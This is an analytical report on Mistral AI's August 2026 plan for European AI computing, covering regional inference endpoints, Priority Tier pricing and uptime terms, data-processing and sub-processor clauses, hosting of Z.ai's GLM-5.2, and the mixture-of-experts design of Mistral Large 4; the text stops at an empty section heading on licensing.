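# Mistral's 2026 plan for AI computing in Europe: regional inference, open models and long-term capacity contracts

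## What Mistral announced in August 2026

On 11 August 2026 Mistral AI, a French developer of artificial intelligence models, announced three steps towards what it calls AI sovereignty, meaning control by a country or an organisation over the AI it relies on. Customers could now choose whether Mistral processes their requests in Europe or in the United States. Mistral would start to host models from other developers, the first of them Chinese. A group of large companies had also made multi-year commitments to buy computing capacity, or "compute", which would help Mistral build up to 1 gigawatt of it in Europe by 2030. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) sets out the plan. Its central argument is that Europe will not control the AI its companies and public bodies come to rely on unless it can count on having enough compute.

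### A company that began with open models

Three French researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, had worked at Google DeepMind. Guillaume Lample, the chief scientist, and Timothée Lacroix, the chief technology officer, came from Meta. In September 2023 they released their first model, Mistral 7B, with open weights.

Weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's output. Mistral 7B has about 7 billion of them. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download them, run the model privately and train it further on their own material, within the terms of the licence. Mistral chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Open weights do not normally come with the training data, so users can run and alter the model but usually cannot rebuild it from scratch.

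The founders argued for open models in Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023). A business that uses a closed model over the internet depends on the provider's choices about content and risks leaking its own intellectual property. If it has the model's weights, it can choose a model of the right size and cost, set its own guardrails and keep its data on its own machines, and outsiders can audit the model for flaws. The founders hoped to build "a credible alternative to the emerging AI oligopoly". They also planned from the outset to sell proprietary models alongside the open ones. Mistral's first large model, released in February 2024, was proprietary, while Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has an open-source Apache 2.0 licence.

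Open weights give a user control over the model but don't supply the hardware to run it. Mistral's later business grew out of the need for that hardware.

### Inference, tokens and Mistral Compute

*Regional inference*, a page of Mistral AI's technical documentation, defines inference as the step in which a model processes an input and generates an output. Training is the earlier step that produces the model's weights. Language models work on tokens, pieces of text that may be a whole word or part of one. The model processes the tokens of the request, then generates its answer one token at a time, with a further round of calculation for each. Providers therefore charge by the token, usually per million, with separate prices for input and output.

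Customers are using many more tokens than before. At a conference in Paris in May 2026, Lample called AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks in the background, "extremely token-hungry" (VentureBeat, 2026). Processing each token takes time on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, and GPUs are expensive and scarce.

Mistral was already running its models for paying customers when it launched Mistral Compute on 11 June 2025 and began offering GPUs for rent as well. The service ranged from bare servers to a fully managed platform, and Mistral promised tens of thousands of GPUs from the American company Nvidia (Mistral AI, *Mistral Compute*, 2025). It aimed the service at countries and industries "waiting for an alternative to US or China-based cloud and AI providers". The launch partners included BNP Paribas, Orange, Thales and the French railway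 company SNCF.

According to the timeline on Mistral AI's product page, *AI Cloud*, the first machines began serving production work in February 2026 and the first outside customers arrived in March. Mistral had therefore been renting out computing capacity for about five months when it made the August announcement. By then it had 1,000 employees and a revenue target of €1 billion for 2026. Mensch described the business as "transforming electrons into tokens and intelligence", and was telling customers that an AI provider needs "to own the full stack", from the data centre up to the application.

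### The three steps

Mistral says most of its customers run its models inside their own data centres or cloud environments. The first step is for customers who want Mistral to run some of the work for them, and it has two parts. A Regional Endpoint is a web address where customers send requests to be processed in a chosen region, either Europe or the United States. Mistral still allows limited transfers outside the region to sub-processors, the other companies it engages to handle customers' data. The second part, Priority Tier, moves a customer's requests ahead of ordinary traffic when demand is high and comes with a service-level agreement, a contractual promise about the share of time the service is up. Mistral claims to be the only European AI lab that offers both a choice of region and a guaranteed level of service.

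The second step widens the choice of models. Until August, Mistral's platform ran only the company's own models, according to Techzine's *Mistral to host external models, Chinese Z.ai to be first*. Mistral has now committed to hosting open-weight models from other developers under the same regional controls and service commitments, beginning with GLM-5.2 from the Beijing company Z.ai. It reasoned that businesses now use several models, with one for long reasoning, another for cheap high-volume work and perhaps a third that they have trained on their own data, and would rather keep them all with one host.

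The third step concerns capacity that mostly does not exist yet. Mistral is assembling what it calls an anchor group of customers. Each commits to spending over several years, and Mistral converts that commitment into European Compute Units, which are claims on infrastructure it will build. According to The Next Web's *Five of Europe's biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* (2026), the first five members are ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines; Amadeus, a travel technology company; Capgemini, a consultancy; CMA CGM, a shipping group; and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Mistral argues that pooling their demand can support building on a scale that no single participant could secure.

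These parts stood at very different stages on the day.

| Part of the announcement | Status on 11 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regional Endpoints | On sale ("generally available"), at a surcharge |
| Priority Tier | In public preview, by arrangement with Mistral |
| GLM-5.2 and other developers' open models | Coming "soon", according to Techzine |
| European Compute Units | First commitments in place, for capacity still to come |
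| Up to 1 GW in Europe by 2030 | A target |

Under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, a model in public preview is close to final, but Mistral may change it without notice or retire it before general availability. If the same is true of services in preview, a company that moved critical work to Priority Tier in August was relying on terms that could still change.

VentureBeat had already reported the 1 GW target in May, along with an interim goal of 200 megawatts by 2027. In August, Mistral added named customers prepared to commit money towards the target. This matters because lenders and investors look for committed demand before they pay for a data centre.

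Mistral says AI sovereignty rests on "operational control, choice of intelligence, and assured access to compute", and the steps it announced match these foundations in order. The claim is reasonable as far as it goes. A company that can choose among excellent models but has nowhere to run them controls very little, and so does a company that has plenty of GPUs but depends on a single model supplier that may withdraw its product.

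The fit is weakest on operational control. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers decides when to update the model, who may use it and when to switch it off. If it moves that work to a Regional Endpoint, Mistral makes those decisions, but the bank no longer has to buy or maintain the capacity. Mistral presents the endpoints as a complement to customers' own infrastructure, which is fair. But they improve control mainly for customers who would otherwise use a service with no commitment about location, including Mistral's own global endpoint.

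Mistral is also somewhat ambiguous about whose control is at stake. It writes of "every enterprise and country" as though the two had the same interest. They often do, but when a European company selects the US region, it is exercising the choice Mistral offers in a way that does not benefit Europe as a whole. The anchor group raises the same issue, since Mistral expects the group's pooled demand to help determine what gets built, where, and for whom. That would give influence to the companies that sign, one of which belongs to the French state, but not directly to European governments in general or to smaller firms that cannot commit for years ahead.

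### Why the plan is stated in gigawatts

Mistral states its target in electrical power, as is usual for data centres. An ordinary server draws a few hundred watts, about a fifth of what a hair dryer uses, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The GPU servers that run AI models draw considerably more. A large data centre holds tens of thousands of machines and can need 100 megawatts (MW), roughly the demand of 75,000 homes. At that ratio, 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, would supply about 750,000 homes.

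Power is a more useful measure than floor area because it limits how many chips can run at once. Power capacity also outlasts the chips, since an operator may replace its GPUs every few years but keep the grid connection and cooling. However, a megawatt does not correspond to a fixed quantity of AI work. Newer chips generally produce more tokens from the same electricity, so a gigawatt in 2030 should do considerably more work than a gigawatt today, though nobody can say precisely how much more.

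The 2030 target is some 25 times the capacity of the site south of Paris where Mistral has trained models since early 2026, which is about 40 MW. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data centre in operation in November 2026, which Amazon runs for the American AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, had reached about 1,037 MW. The city of San Diego, by comparison, draws around 800 MW on average. Mistral is therefore aiming to have about as much capacity across all its European sites in 2030 as one American site had four years earlier. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI counts only the power available to the computing equipment, leaving out cooling and other overheads, and Mistral does not say in the announcement whether its figure includes them.

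A gigawatt would still be a large addition for Europe. How far it would make European AI sovereign depends on the definition of "sovereign", which people use to mean at least three different things.

### Three meanings of "sovereign"

If a doctor in Lyon keeps old patient files in a rented storage room across the city, the rental company's staff hold the keys, run the alarm and could lock the doctor out in a dispute over the bill. If the company has an American parent, a US court might order that parent to produce the files, even though they have never left Lyon. Moving the files to one of the company's rooms closer to the surgery would not change who holds the keys or what the court could order.

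An AI service that summarises the doctor's letters raises the same three issues.

**Where the data is.** A Regional Endpoint chiefly offers data residency, which is a commitment about where a provider stores or processes data. The commitment covers the processing of the letter and the summary. Mistral may still handle account settings, billing and usage records elsewhere.

The tutorial *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership) from operational sovereignty, which depends on being able to monitor and reliably control the computing, network and energy systems. A government could own a data centre outright and still lack operational sovereignty if only a foreign contractor knew how to run it. Mistral operates the machines behind a Regional Endpoint, while a hospital that runs downloaded weights on its own servers operates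 them itself.

**Whose law applies.** *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, explains that states claim authority over a data centre on more than one ground. The territorial principle gives a state jurisdiction over what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle gives it jurisdiction over its citizens and companies wherever they act. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to answer government requests for data wherever it is stored. A data centre in France under an American operator can therefore be subject to French and American demands at once. Mistral's French nationality is an advantage here, but if an American supplier handles part of the service, the United States could still claim jurisdiction.

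According to the same review, a government with jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily control the machines or the data in it.

European institutions have started to treat these meanings separately when they buy cloud services. In its own procurement, the European Commission (2026) scores providers on 48 criteria in eight categories, including data and AI, operations, and law and jurisdiction. It also grades them by level, with "data sovereignty" two levels below "full sovereignty". For the legal category, it assesses how far a provider is anchored in European jurisdiction and "insulated from external legal claims", which depends on more than where its servers are.

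Mistral's announcement uses "sovereignty" in all three senses without distinguishing them. The Next Web reads Mistral's use of the term as "jurisdiction over where the weights run, not where they came from", which explains how a Chinese model can be part of a European sovereignty plan. That reading also leaves out the hardware. Lacroix acknowledged in June 2026 that Europe has no equivalent to the mostly American chips on which AI runs, and said that "today it's really about getting control where we can" (Fortune, 2026). The Commission's framework scores that kind of dependence under a separate heading, supply chain.

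## Choosing where a model runs and paying for priority

Mistral's Regional Endpoints let customers choose where a model runs, while its Priority Tier lets them pay for priority. A hospital may have a rule against letting patients' letters leave Europe, while a bank may care more about how quickly its chatbot answers customers. Regional Endpoints cost 10% extra and Priority Tier costs 75% extra. Mistral's commitments in return are harder to work out than the prices, because they are spread across technical documentation, a data agreement and commercial terms that the company revised in both August and September.

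### One request, three addresses

When a hospital uses a Mistral model to summarise a doctor's letter, its software sends the text to Mistral's application programming interface (API), which lets other programs use Mistral's models over the internet. The software also sends a secret key that identifies the hospital's account. Mistral has three web addresses for such requests, one global, one for the EU and one for the United States. All three use the same names for models, so a programmer can switch between them by changing one setting.

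If the programmer doesn't change that setting, the letter goes to the global endpoint. It may well stay in Europe, but Mistral AI makes no commitment about where the model runs.

The EU endpoint uses several data centres in "EU and EFTA countries". The members of EFTA, the European Free Trade Association, are Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland, so a request to the EU endpoint can leave the EU. This makes little difference for data protection, because the first three apply the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the European Commission recognises Swiss law as adequate. A public body whose rules specify only the EU would need to check whether the endpoint meets them. The US endpoint uses several data centres in the United States.

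Using either regional address costs 1.1 times the list price. The surcharge applies to input tokens, output tokens and cached text, which Mistral has already processed and can reuse more cheaply, such as long sets of standing instructions. Some customers will choose a region just for speed, because a nearby data centre responds sooner.

Other customers may have thought they already had European processing. In July 2026, Mistral AI's *Where do you store my data or my Organization's data?* stated that data was "hosted in the European Union" by default and that the American endpoint was optional. If "hosted" refers to where data is stored and not to where the model runs, this is consistent with the global endpoint having no fixed location. But customers who took the default to mean European processing now have to change a setting and pay 10% more for Mistral to commit to it.

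### What stays in the region

The commitment covers only inference. Mistral also has to check the hospital's key and usage limits before the model runs and count the tokens for billing afterwards. The systems that do this, called the control plane, may be outside the region. According to Mistral AI, they also handle access management and usage analytics. None of this data should include the letter itself, but it could show when and how much the hospital uses AI.

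Other customer data may leave the region through the limited transfers to sub-processors that Mistral allows. Mistral AI refers customers to its Trust Center, its website for security and privacy documents, for the details.

For many customers, the restrictions on features will matter more. The regional endpoints handle self-contained requests, where the service answers a text prompt and doesn't need to keep any data afterwards. Three services that do need to keep data are unavailable: Agents, which tracks a task over many steps; Batch, which collects large jobs and processes them within 24 hours; and the Files API, which stores documents that customers upload.

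Function calling is the only model tool that works regionally. The model replies with a structured request, such as one to look up a patient's last appointment, and the hospital's own software carries it out and sends back the result. The hospital can still build an agent on the EU endpoint, but it has to write and run the software that keeps track of the task.

Combining regional requests with services that lack regional support is risky. Mistral AI warns that if a workload depends on an unsupported feature, its regional guarantees "for that workload do not apply". It doesn't define a workload. If the hospital stores its letters through the Files API at the global address and sends their text to the EU endpoint for summarising, it is unclear whether the guarantee still covers the summarising or is lost for the whole job. The hospital would want Mistral's answer in writing. It would also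 need to check that the EU endpoint offers its chosen model, since Mistral hosts different models in different regions.

### Checking where a request went

Mistral AI advises customers who may face an audit to log the address called, the model, the time and the identifier returned with the answer for every regional request. This is sensible because many companies pass their requests through a gateway or monitoring tool, and the log would reveal a wrong setting there that could otherwise send traffic to the global address for months unnoticed.

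The hospital's own software writes the log, so it would show the address to which the request was sent, but not what happened after it arrived. Mistral's systems then pick a data centre and a machine, and the customer can see neither. Response time would rarely reveal the location, because a signal can cross the Atlantic and return in about a tenth of a second, a delay that is easy to miss when a large model may need several seconds to write its answer. Mistral claims only that the logs help confirm where a request "was sent".

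Customers depend on Mistral for evidence about the processing itself. Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) governs how the company handles personal data for its customers. The March 2026 version lets a customer request documents that demonstrate compliance. If the documents do not reasonably satisfy the customer, it may carry out one on-site audit a year, with 90 days' notice and an auditor both sides choose. The customer pays the whole cost, and the findings are Mistral's confidential information. A ministry or a large bank could manage such an audit, but a small clinic will in practice have to rely on what Mistral tells it.

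Mistral normally keeps API inputs and outputs for 30 days after answering, to look for abuse, according to the policy text in *Mistral AI Privacy Policy*, published by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Open Terms Archive's *Mistral AI retains API prompts and outputs for 30 days* (2024) dates the practice to May 2024. So if the hospital sends a letter to the EU endpoint and does nothing else, Mistral processes it in Europe and then keeps a copy for 30 days.

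To avoid that, the hospital has to ask for zero data retention, under which Mistral keeps inputs and outputs only as long as it needs to produce the answer. Customers must give a legitimate reason, and Mistral may refuse, according to Mistral AI's *Zero data retention*. Customers with zero retention on the global endpoint still get no promise about where the model runs, so a hospital that wants one has to arrange it separately.

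Zero retention is unavailable for Agents, Batch files and the Files API, which the regional endpoints also lack. A service that stores a file for later use can't delete it at once. Mistral AI also excludes its experimental and public preview models from zero retention. The training opt-out is a separate setting that controls whether Mistral may use eligible data to improve its models, and customers can choose it without zero retention.

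### The companies behind the service

A sub-processor might store error reports or supply the machines on which a model runs. By accepting the data agreement, a customer authorises Mistral in advance to appoint any sub-processor. Mistral must bind each one to the same standard of data protection, answer for its failures, and publish an up-to-date list. According to Mistral AI's *Who are your subprocessors, and how can I stay updated on changes?*, the list is in the Trust Center, where customers can sign up for an email when the company adds or removes a name.

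A customer has ten days to object to a new name and must have reasonable grounds under data protection law. The two sides then negotiate. If they fail to agree, Mistral may end the contract or withdraw the affected product.

Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, a profile in an unofficial directory of European suppliers, gives an outsider's version of the list as of May 2026. It names Google Cloud as the main supplier of computing for Mistral's API, with Ireland as the default location. Google is American, so US legal demands could apply. The profile is only a rough guide, because its compilers inferred some entries from technical traces such as web server response headers, and several of the companies they name serve only Mistral's marketing site or its email. It also predates the general availability of the Regional Endpoints by three months. Mistral describes the GPUs behind its endpoints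 as "managed by Mistral", which could include machines it rents.

Until 10 February 2025, Mistral limited its processing of personal data on Google Cloud to Ireland. It then added the United States, as Schneider (2025) reported in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA* for Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to companies' terms. In the same revision, Mistral narrowed its duty to inform customers. It had promised to notify them of "any changes" to its list of sub-processors, but the new terms required notice only when it added or replaced one. Schneider pointed out that the new wording would not have required Mistral to announce the addition of the United States, because Google was already on the list.

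In April 2025, Mistral AI still told customers on a help page that its servers were in Sweden. This may have referred only to its main servers, but a customer who relied on the page would have had incomplete information.

The narrower duty remains in the 2026 agreement. Mistral promises to email subscribers about the "addition or replacement" of a supplier. Another clause provides for notice of "any changes" to the list, but only before Mistral engages a new company. On a natural reading, a supplier already on the list could start processing data in another country without notice to customers.

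The EU endpoint lets customers buy a commitment about where inference takes place, which gives them some protection they lacked in 2025. The commitment's fit with the data agreement is less clear than it should be. In the agreement, customers give Mistral general permission to transfer personal data to countries whose protection the European Commission considers adequate, and to other countries with safeguards. The agreement prevails where it conflicts with the rest of the contract. A customer could argue that choosing the EU endpoint is an instruction, and that Mistral has agreed to process personal data only on instructions. That argument is reasonable, but writing the region into the contract would be safer.

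Mistral updated the agreement on 27 July 2026, two weeks before the announcement, and ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Data Processing Addendum* shows the same version still in place on 21 October. The main change is that Mistral may now train its models on customers' personal data unless they have opted out, whereas the earlier text also exempted anyone using a product that was opted out by default. ConductAtlas considers the practical effect the same, but a hospital would still be prudent to check its opt-out setting.

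### Paying to go first

Paying for a region doesn't guarantee that the model will respond quickly. The risk of congestion may even be higher, because Mistral can't send regional requests to spare machines in the United States when demand in Europe is high.

GPUs can work on many requests at once, but when too many arrive, some have to wait. According to Mistral AI's *Priority Tier*, priority requests should still get answers in seconds, compared with "seconds to minutes" for standard service.

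To use Priority Tier, a customer tells Mistral which models it wants and how much traffic it expects, and Mistral sets a limit for each model, for instance in tokens per minute. Developers then mark the requests that should get priority, and Mistral treats the rest as standard. A marked request goes to the front only if the account has an active agreement, the model is set up for priority, the customer is within its limit, and Mistral has free priority capacity for that model and region. Otherwise it joins the ordinary queue.

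This fallback is better than a refusal, and Mistral handles the request as standard traffic, which should mean the standard price. Each response includes a field naming the tier, so developers can count how often they lost priority. Mistral describes no equivalent field for the region. But customers can be least certain of getting priority at the busiest times, when priority capacity is most likely to run out. Priority Tier reorders the queue without adding machines, so nobody would gain if every customer bought it. This is presumably why Mistral limits each customer's share and may require notice of an increase.

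### When the service fails

Mistral promises 99.5% uptime for Priority Tier, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month and nearly 44 hours over a year. Standard service has no uptime commitment, so a hospital that pays 10% extra for the EU endpoint but doesn't buy Priority Tier has none.

The 99.5% uptime figure means little without a definition of downtime. A contract has to specify whether the service counts as down when one request in ten fails, whether planned maintenance or a supplier's breakdown is excluded, and, for Priority Tier, whether a request that fell back to the ordinary queue counts as a failure. Mistral AI gives the figure without addressing these points or naming any compensation. Its *Additional Terms* (2025), which cover the use of its hosted products, contain no uptime figure, list of exclusions or scheme of credits. Mistral may well agree these points with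 each customer, since it sets up every Priority Tier account individually, but a company comparing suppliers would then learn them only by negotiating.

OVHcloud, a French cloud provider, does publish such terms, so customers can read them before they buy. The terms are not generous. Under the *AI Service Level Agreement* on its American site, a customer's only remedy is credits of up to 30% of the month's invoice, and OVHcloud relies solely on its own monitoring records to decide whether the service was unavailable.

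Without a negotiated remedy, a Mistral customer must rely on the standard commercial terms, which offer little. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* reproduces parts of the version dated 25 September 2026. Payments are "non-refundable, non-cancellable, and non-creditable", so any scheme of credits would need an exception. Neither side can recover indirect losses, such as business that a bank loses while its chatbot is down. Each side's total liability is capped at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Mistral provides its products and documentation "as is", without warranties, and the documentation includes the 99.5% figure and the details of regional processing. A signed contract could override these terms, so customers have good reason to insist on one.

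Two recent revisions to Mistral's terms have weakened the customer's position. ConductAtlas found that on 5 August Mistral removed the exception that kept breaches of confidentiality outside its liability cap. If Mistral leaked the hospital's letters, the hospital's claim would now presumably fall under the same limit as any other. On 25 September Mistral ended customers' right to object to a material change and stay on the old terms for up to 12 months. Customers who object must now stop using the service before the change takes effect, which is a poor remedy for a company that has built its systems around a particular endpoint. Changes that are minor, or that Mistral makes for legal or security reasons, apply at once.

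Mistral claims to be the only European AI lab that offers both a choice of region and a guaranteed level of service. The claim is plausible for labs, since few European companies both train large language models and sell access to them. But a customer who wants to run an open model in Europe can also use a hosting company that doesn't train models. EUrouter's *GLM 5.2* lists eight companies that serve Z.ai's model, including Scaleway and Mistral itself. EUrouter, which passes requests to European hosts, guarantees that the data stays in the EU. OVHcloud's published terms show that a European host can also make an uptime commitment for AI services. The distinction between labs and hosts therefore matters more to Mistral's standing as a developer than to the hospital.

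### A month's bill

Mistral AI's *Pricing* for 12 August 2026 listed GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. A company that sends the model 2 billion tokens in a month and receives 400 million in return would pay $2,800 for input (2,000 × $1.40) and $1,760 for output (400 × $4.40), or $4,560 in total. The same usage would cost $5,016 on a regional endpoint and $7,980 at the priority rate.

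The table gives the same calculation for two of Mistral's own models at their August prices.

| Model | List price | Regional (×1.1) | Priority (×1.75) | Both, if the surcharges multiply (×1.925) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $4,560 | $5,016 | $7,980 | $8,778 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | $6,000 | $6,600 | $10,500 | $11,550 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $1,600 | $1,760 | $2,800 | $3,080 |

The choice of model affects the bill more than either surcharge does. For example, Mistral Large 3 with priority costs less than GLM-5.2 at list price. This compares only prices, and the models differ in ability and may use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

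The company may not be able to buy priority for GLM-5.2. Mistral said in the announcement that other developers' models would run with the same service commitments as its own. But it describes Priority Tier as a way to get predictable access to "hosted Mistral models", and tells customers to confirm that their model is eligible. The $7,980 price is hypothetical until Mistral confirms that GLM-5.2 qualifies.

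The last column is also uncertain. Mistral defines each surcharge as a multiple of the standard list price and does not explain how they combine. If they multiply, the GLM-5.2 bill is $8,778, and if they add up to 85%, it is $8,436. Mistral's price list of 31 August also offered "Enterprise APIs" with regional controls, service-level agreements, higher limits and premium support for "75% above list pricing on select APIs". If this package is Priority Tier under another name, its price already includes the regional surcharge and the company pays $7,980. That seems the most natural reading of the price list, but the bill could be up to $798 a month higher, so it would be worth asking Mistral.

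Few companies would give every request priority. If a fifth of the tokens went at the priority rate and the rest at list price, the bill on the global endpoint would be $5,244. Caching can save more than this use of priority adds. By 31 August, Mistral AI had cut GLM-5.2's price for cached input from $0.26 to $0.14 per million tokens, which is a tenth of the ordinary input rate. A company that could reuse half its input would pay $3,300 at list price or $3,630 in-region. Mistral applies the priority multiplier after the cache discount, so caching also lowers the price of priority requests.

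For work that can wait, the regional premium is much larger than 10%. Batch jobs cost half the normal price, according to Mistral AI's *Models and inference*, and the regional endpoints do not offer Batch. If GLM-5.2 qualifies for the discount, a company that could leave all its requests to run overnight would pay $2,280 on the global endpoint and $5,016 in Europe, which is 2.2 times as much.

On 29 September Mistral deprecated GLM-5.2, meaning it no longer recommends the model for new projects, and named GLM-5.3 as the replacement, according to Mistral AI's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026). In late October Mistral was charging the same $1.40 and $4.40 for both models.

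## Hosting open models: GLM-5.2 and Mistral Large 4

GLM-5.2, made by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), was the first model on Mistral's platform that Mistral had not trained itself. On 6 October 2026, eight weeks after announcing that it would host GLM-5.2, Mistral previewed a large open model of its own, Mistral Large 4, and it published the weights on 29 October. A European hospital that wants an open model can now choose between a Chinese one and a French one. The hospital's letters should get the same protection with either model on Mistral's EU endpoint, so the choice matters more for how the model behaves and who will make the next version.

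### Why GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026 and published the weights three days later. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gives its size as 753 billion parameters, which take up 1.51 terabytes. The model handles only text and can take in up to a million tokens at once, or about 1,500 pages.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change, share and sell the model as long as they keep the licence notice with it. The licence is free and has no expiry date. The Beijing government advertises these terms in *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* and lists government services, finance and healthcare among the model's uses.

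In *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026), the independent testing company Artificial Analysis gave GLM-5.2 a score of 51 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. That was seven points ahead of the next open models. GLM-5.2 also matched GPT-5.5, a closed model from OpenAI, on a test of realistic office work. However, it used 43,000 output tokens per task, compared with 24,000 for the rival MiniMax-M3, and customers pay for those tokens. On a hard test of factual knowledge, it attempted 47% of the questions and answered 25% of all the questions correctly. Nearly half of the answers it gave were therefore wrong, which makes it unsuitable as a medical reference for hospitals.

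In its announcement, Mistral argues for hosting open models because open weights let customers see inside a model, adapt it and keep what they build with it. It doesn't explain why it started with GLM-5.2. The German IT site famesystems reports that Mistral recommends the model for long documents, coding and agents, which fits the test results.

The licence probably mattered as well. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, was another strong candidate. But Moonshot requires a separate agreement from hosting companies with group revenue above $20 million, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral, with a revenue target of €1 billion, would have had to negotiate with Moonshot, whereas it could host GLM-5.2 without asking Z.ai.

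### What happens to the letter

To host GLM-5.2, Mistral needs a copy of the weights, which Z.ai publishes for anyone to download on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Mistral loads its copy onto GPUs and connects it to the software that receives customers' requests.

When the hospital sends a letter to the EU endpoint, Mistral's software passes the text to the model and returns the summary. Z.ai takes no part in this. The weights are only numbers and can't contact Beijing or anywhere else on their own. Mistral controls the software that handles all the network traffic. An agent needs more care, because a model that can call functions could generate a call that would send data somewhere it shouldn't go. But the hospital's own software carries out those calls and can block them.

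Mistral and its sub-processors can still see the letter, under the same retention and transfer terms as for Mistral's own models. The hospital has to trust Mistral instead of Z.ai.

Z.ai can't withdraw GLM-5.2 from Mistral's servers. If Z.ai deleted the file from Hugging Face, Mistral's copy would still work. Mistral can withdraw the model, though, and it deprecated GLM-5.2 only seven weeks after announcing it. If Mistral switched the model off, the hospital could move to another host or download the weights, an option that customers of a closed model don't have.

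Only Mistral can alter the copy of GLM-5.2 that it hosts. It might train the model further or compress the weights to fit on fewer chips, which can slightly change the answers. A hospital that wants the exact model Z.ai published would have to trust Mistral to serve it unchanged or run its own copy.

| | Z.ai's own service | Mistral's EU endpoint | The hospital's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the letter | Z.ai | Mistral and its sub-processors | The hospital |
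| Who can switch the model off | Z.ai | Mistral | The hospital |
| Who can alter the running copy | Z.ai | Mistral | The hospital |
| Who chose the training data | Z.ai | Z.ai | Z.ai |
| Who decides on the next version | Z.ai | Z.ai | Z.ai |

The last two rows are the same in every column. Moving the model to Europe gives Europeans control over the data and the running copy, but not over how Z.ai made the model or what it makes next.

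### Control over behaviour

Z.ai has not disclosed the training data or the methods specific to GLM-5.2, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. If the model summarises psychiatric letters badly, neither Mistral nor the hospital can look up which texts it learned from. Since 2023, China has also required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If Z.ai trained the model to comply, the effects of that training will remain wherever the model runs. They would hardly affect a discharge letter, but they could bias a foreign ministry's briefing on Taiwan.

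Whoever runs the model can change some of this by giving it standing instructions, filtering its answers or training it further on their own examples. These methods work on behaviour that someone has noticed. They are much less useful against a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, because nobody can rule one out by reading the model's 753 billion parameters. The same is true of Mistral's models, but Mistral knows what it trained them on, and a European customer or regulator can ask.

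A downloaded model has the advantage of staying the same. The hospital can try GLM-5.2 on 500 old letters, have doctors mark the summaries, and rely on the result for as long as its host keeps the same copy running. The provider of a closed model can replace it without changing its name, and the hospital's tests would then be out of date.

### Scaleway hosted it first

European customers could use GLM-5.2 through a European host six weeks before Mistral's announcement. On 1 July, Swiftask (2026), a company that resells access to many AI models, began offering it from Scaleway, a French cloud provider. Swiftask already sold the model from another source, and it told customers that the two versions had the same capabilities but sent their data to different places. It promised that data sent to Scaleway would stay in Europe and that nobody would use it for training.

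Mistral's hosting therefore mainly adds convenience, since Mistral adds nothing to the model and Europe already had a place to run it. A company that already uses Mistral's models can add GLM-5.2 under the same contract, with the same keys and on the same bill. TechCentral.ie compares this with Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, which have long sold models from several developers through one service. Bedrock's range includes Mistral's own models. Factory, which makes coding agents, endorsed the arrangement in Mistral's announcement, and its chief executive said it made data residency and compliance easier to maintain.

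Mistral may also add reliability, but the terms are unclear. Its product page advertises 99.9% uptime for Priority Tier, which would allow 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Its technical documentation lists 99.5%, which would allow 3.6 hours. It is also unclear whether GLM-5.2 qualifies for Priority Tier. A customer choosing between Mistral and Scaleway on reliability would need a contract that states the uptime figure and names GLM-5.2.

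Hosting GLM-5.2 lets Mistral earn money from customers who prefer a Chinese model for some tasks, and those customers don't have to open an account elsewhere. This is worth more to Mistral because its own best model is not the strongest open one.

### What "49 billion active" means

Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, because it has a mixture-of-experts design, as does GLM-5.2. Much of the model is divided into blocks of parameters called experts. For each token, a small component called a router selects the experts most likely to be useful, and the model uses only those. The experts don't correspond neatly to subjects such as law or medicine.

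Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that Large 4's router picks 4 of 128 experts for each token, while one shared expert works on every token. ("Le Chonk", internet slang for a fat cat, is Mistral's nickname for the model.) Maier puts the total at 1.05 trillion parameters and the active number, including the layers that turn text into numbers and back, at 52 billion. The active share is 5%, higher than the roughly 3% of experts chosen, because some parts of the model work on every token. The figures imply that these parts hold very roughly 20 billion parameters and the four chosen experts hold the other 32 billion.

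The number of active parameters largely determines how much calculation each token needs, so Large 4 should need about a fifth more than GLM-5.2, which has 40 billion active. The total number determines how much memory the model needs, because the router may select any expert for the next token, so all of them have to be loaded. The standard version of Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, according to Cornelißen, and a compressed version needs four GB300s. A large bank can buy such a machine, but most hospitals would need someone to host the model for them.

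Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centres. Mistral says it used 3,800 GPUs, while *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports 4,000 and a training time of roughly two months. The model accepts images as well as text, and its training data covered more than 160 languages, including every official EU language. Mistral also promised a European deployment that it would run "independently of other digital service providers and under European law". This commitment goes further than the terms of its Regional Endpoints, which allow some transfers to sub-processors.

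### A licence that restricts hosts

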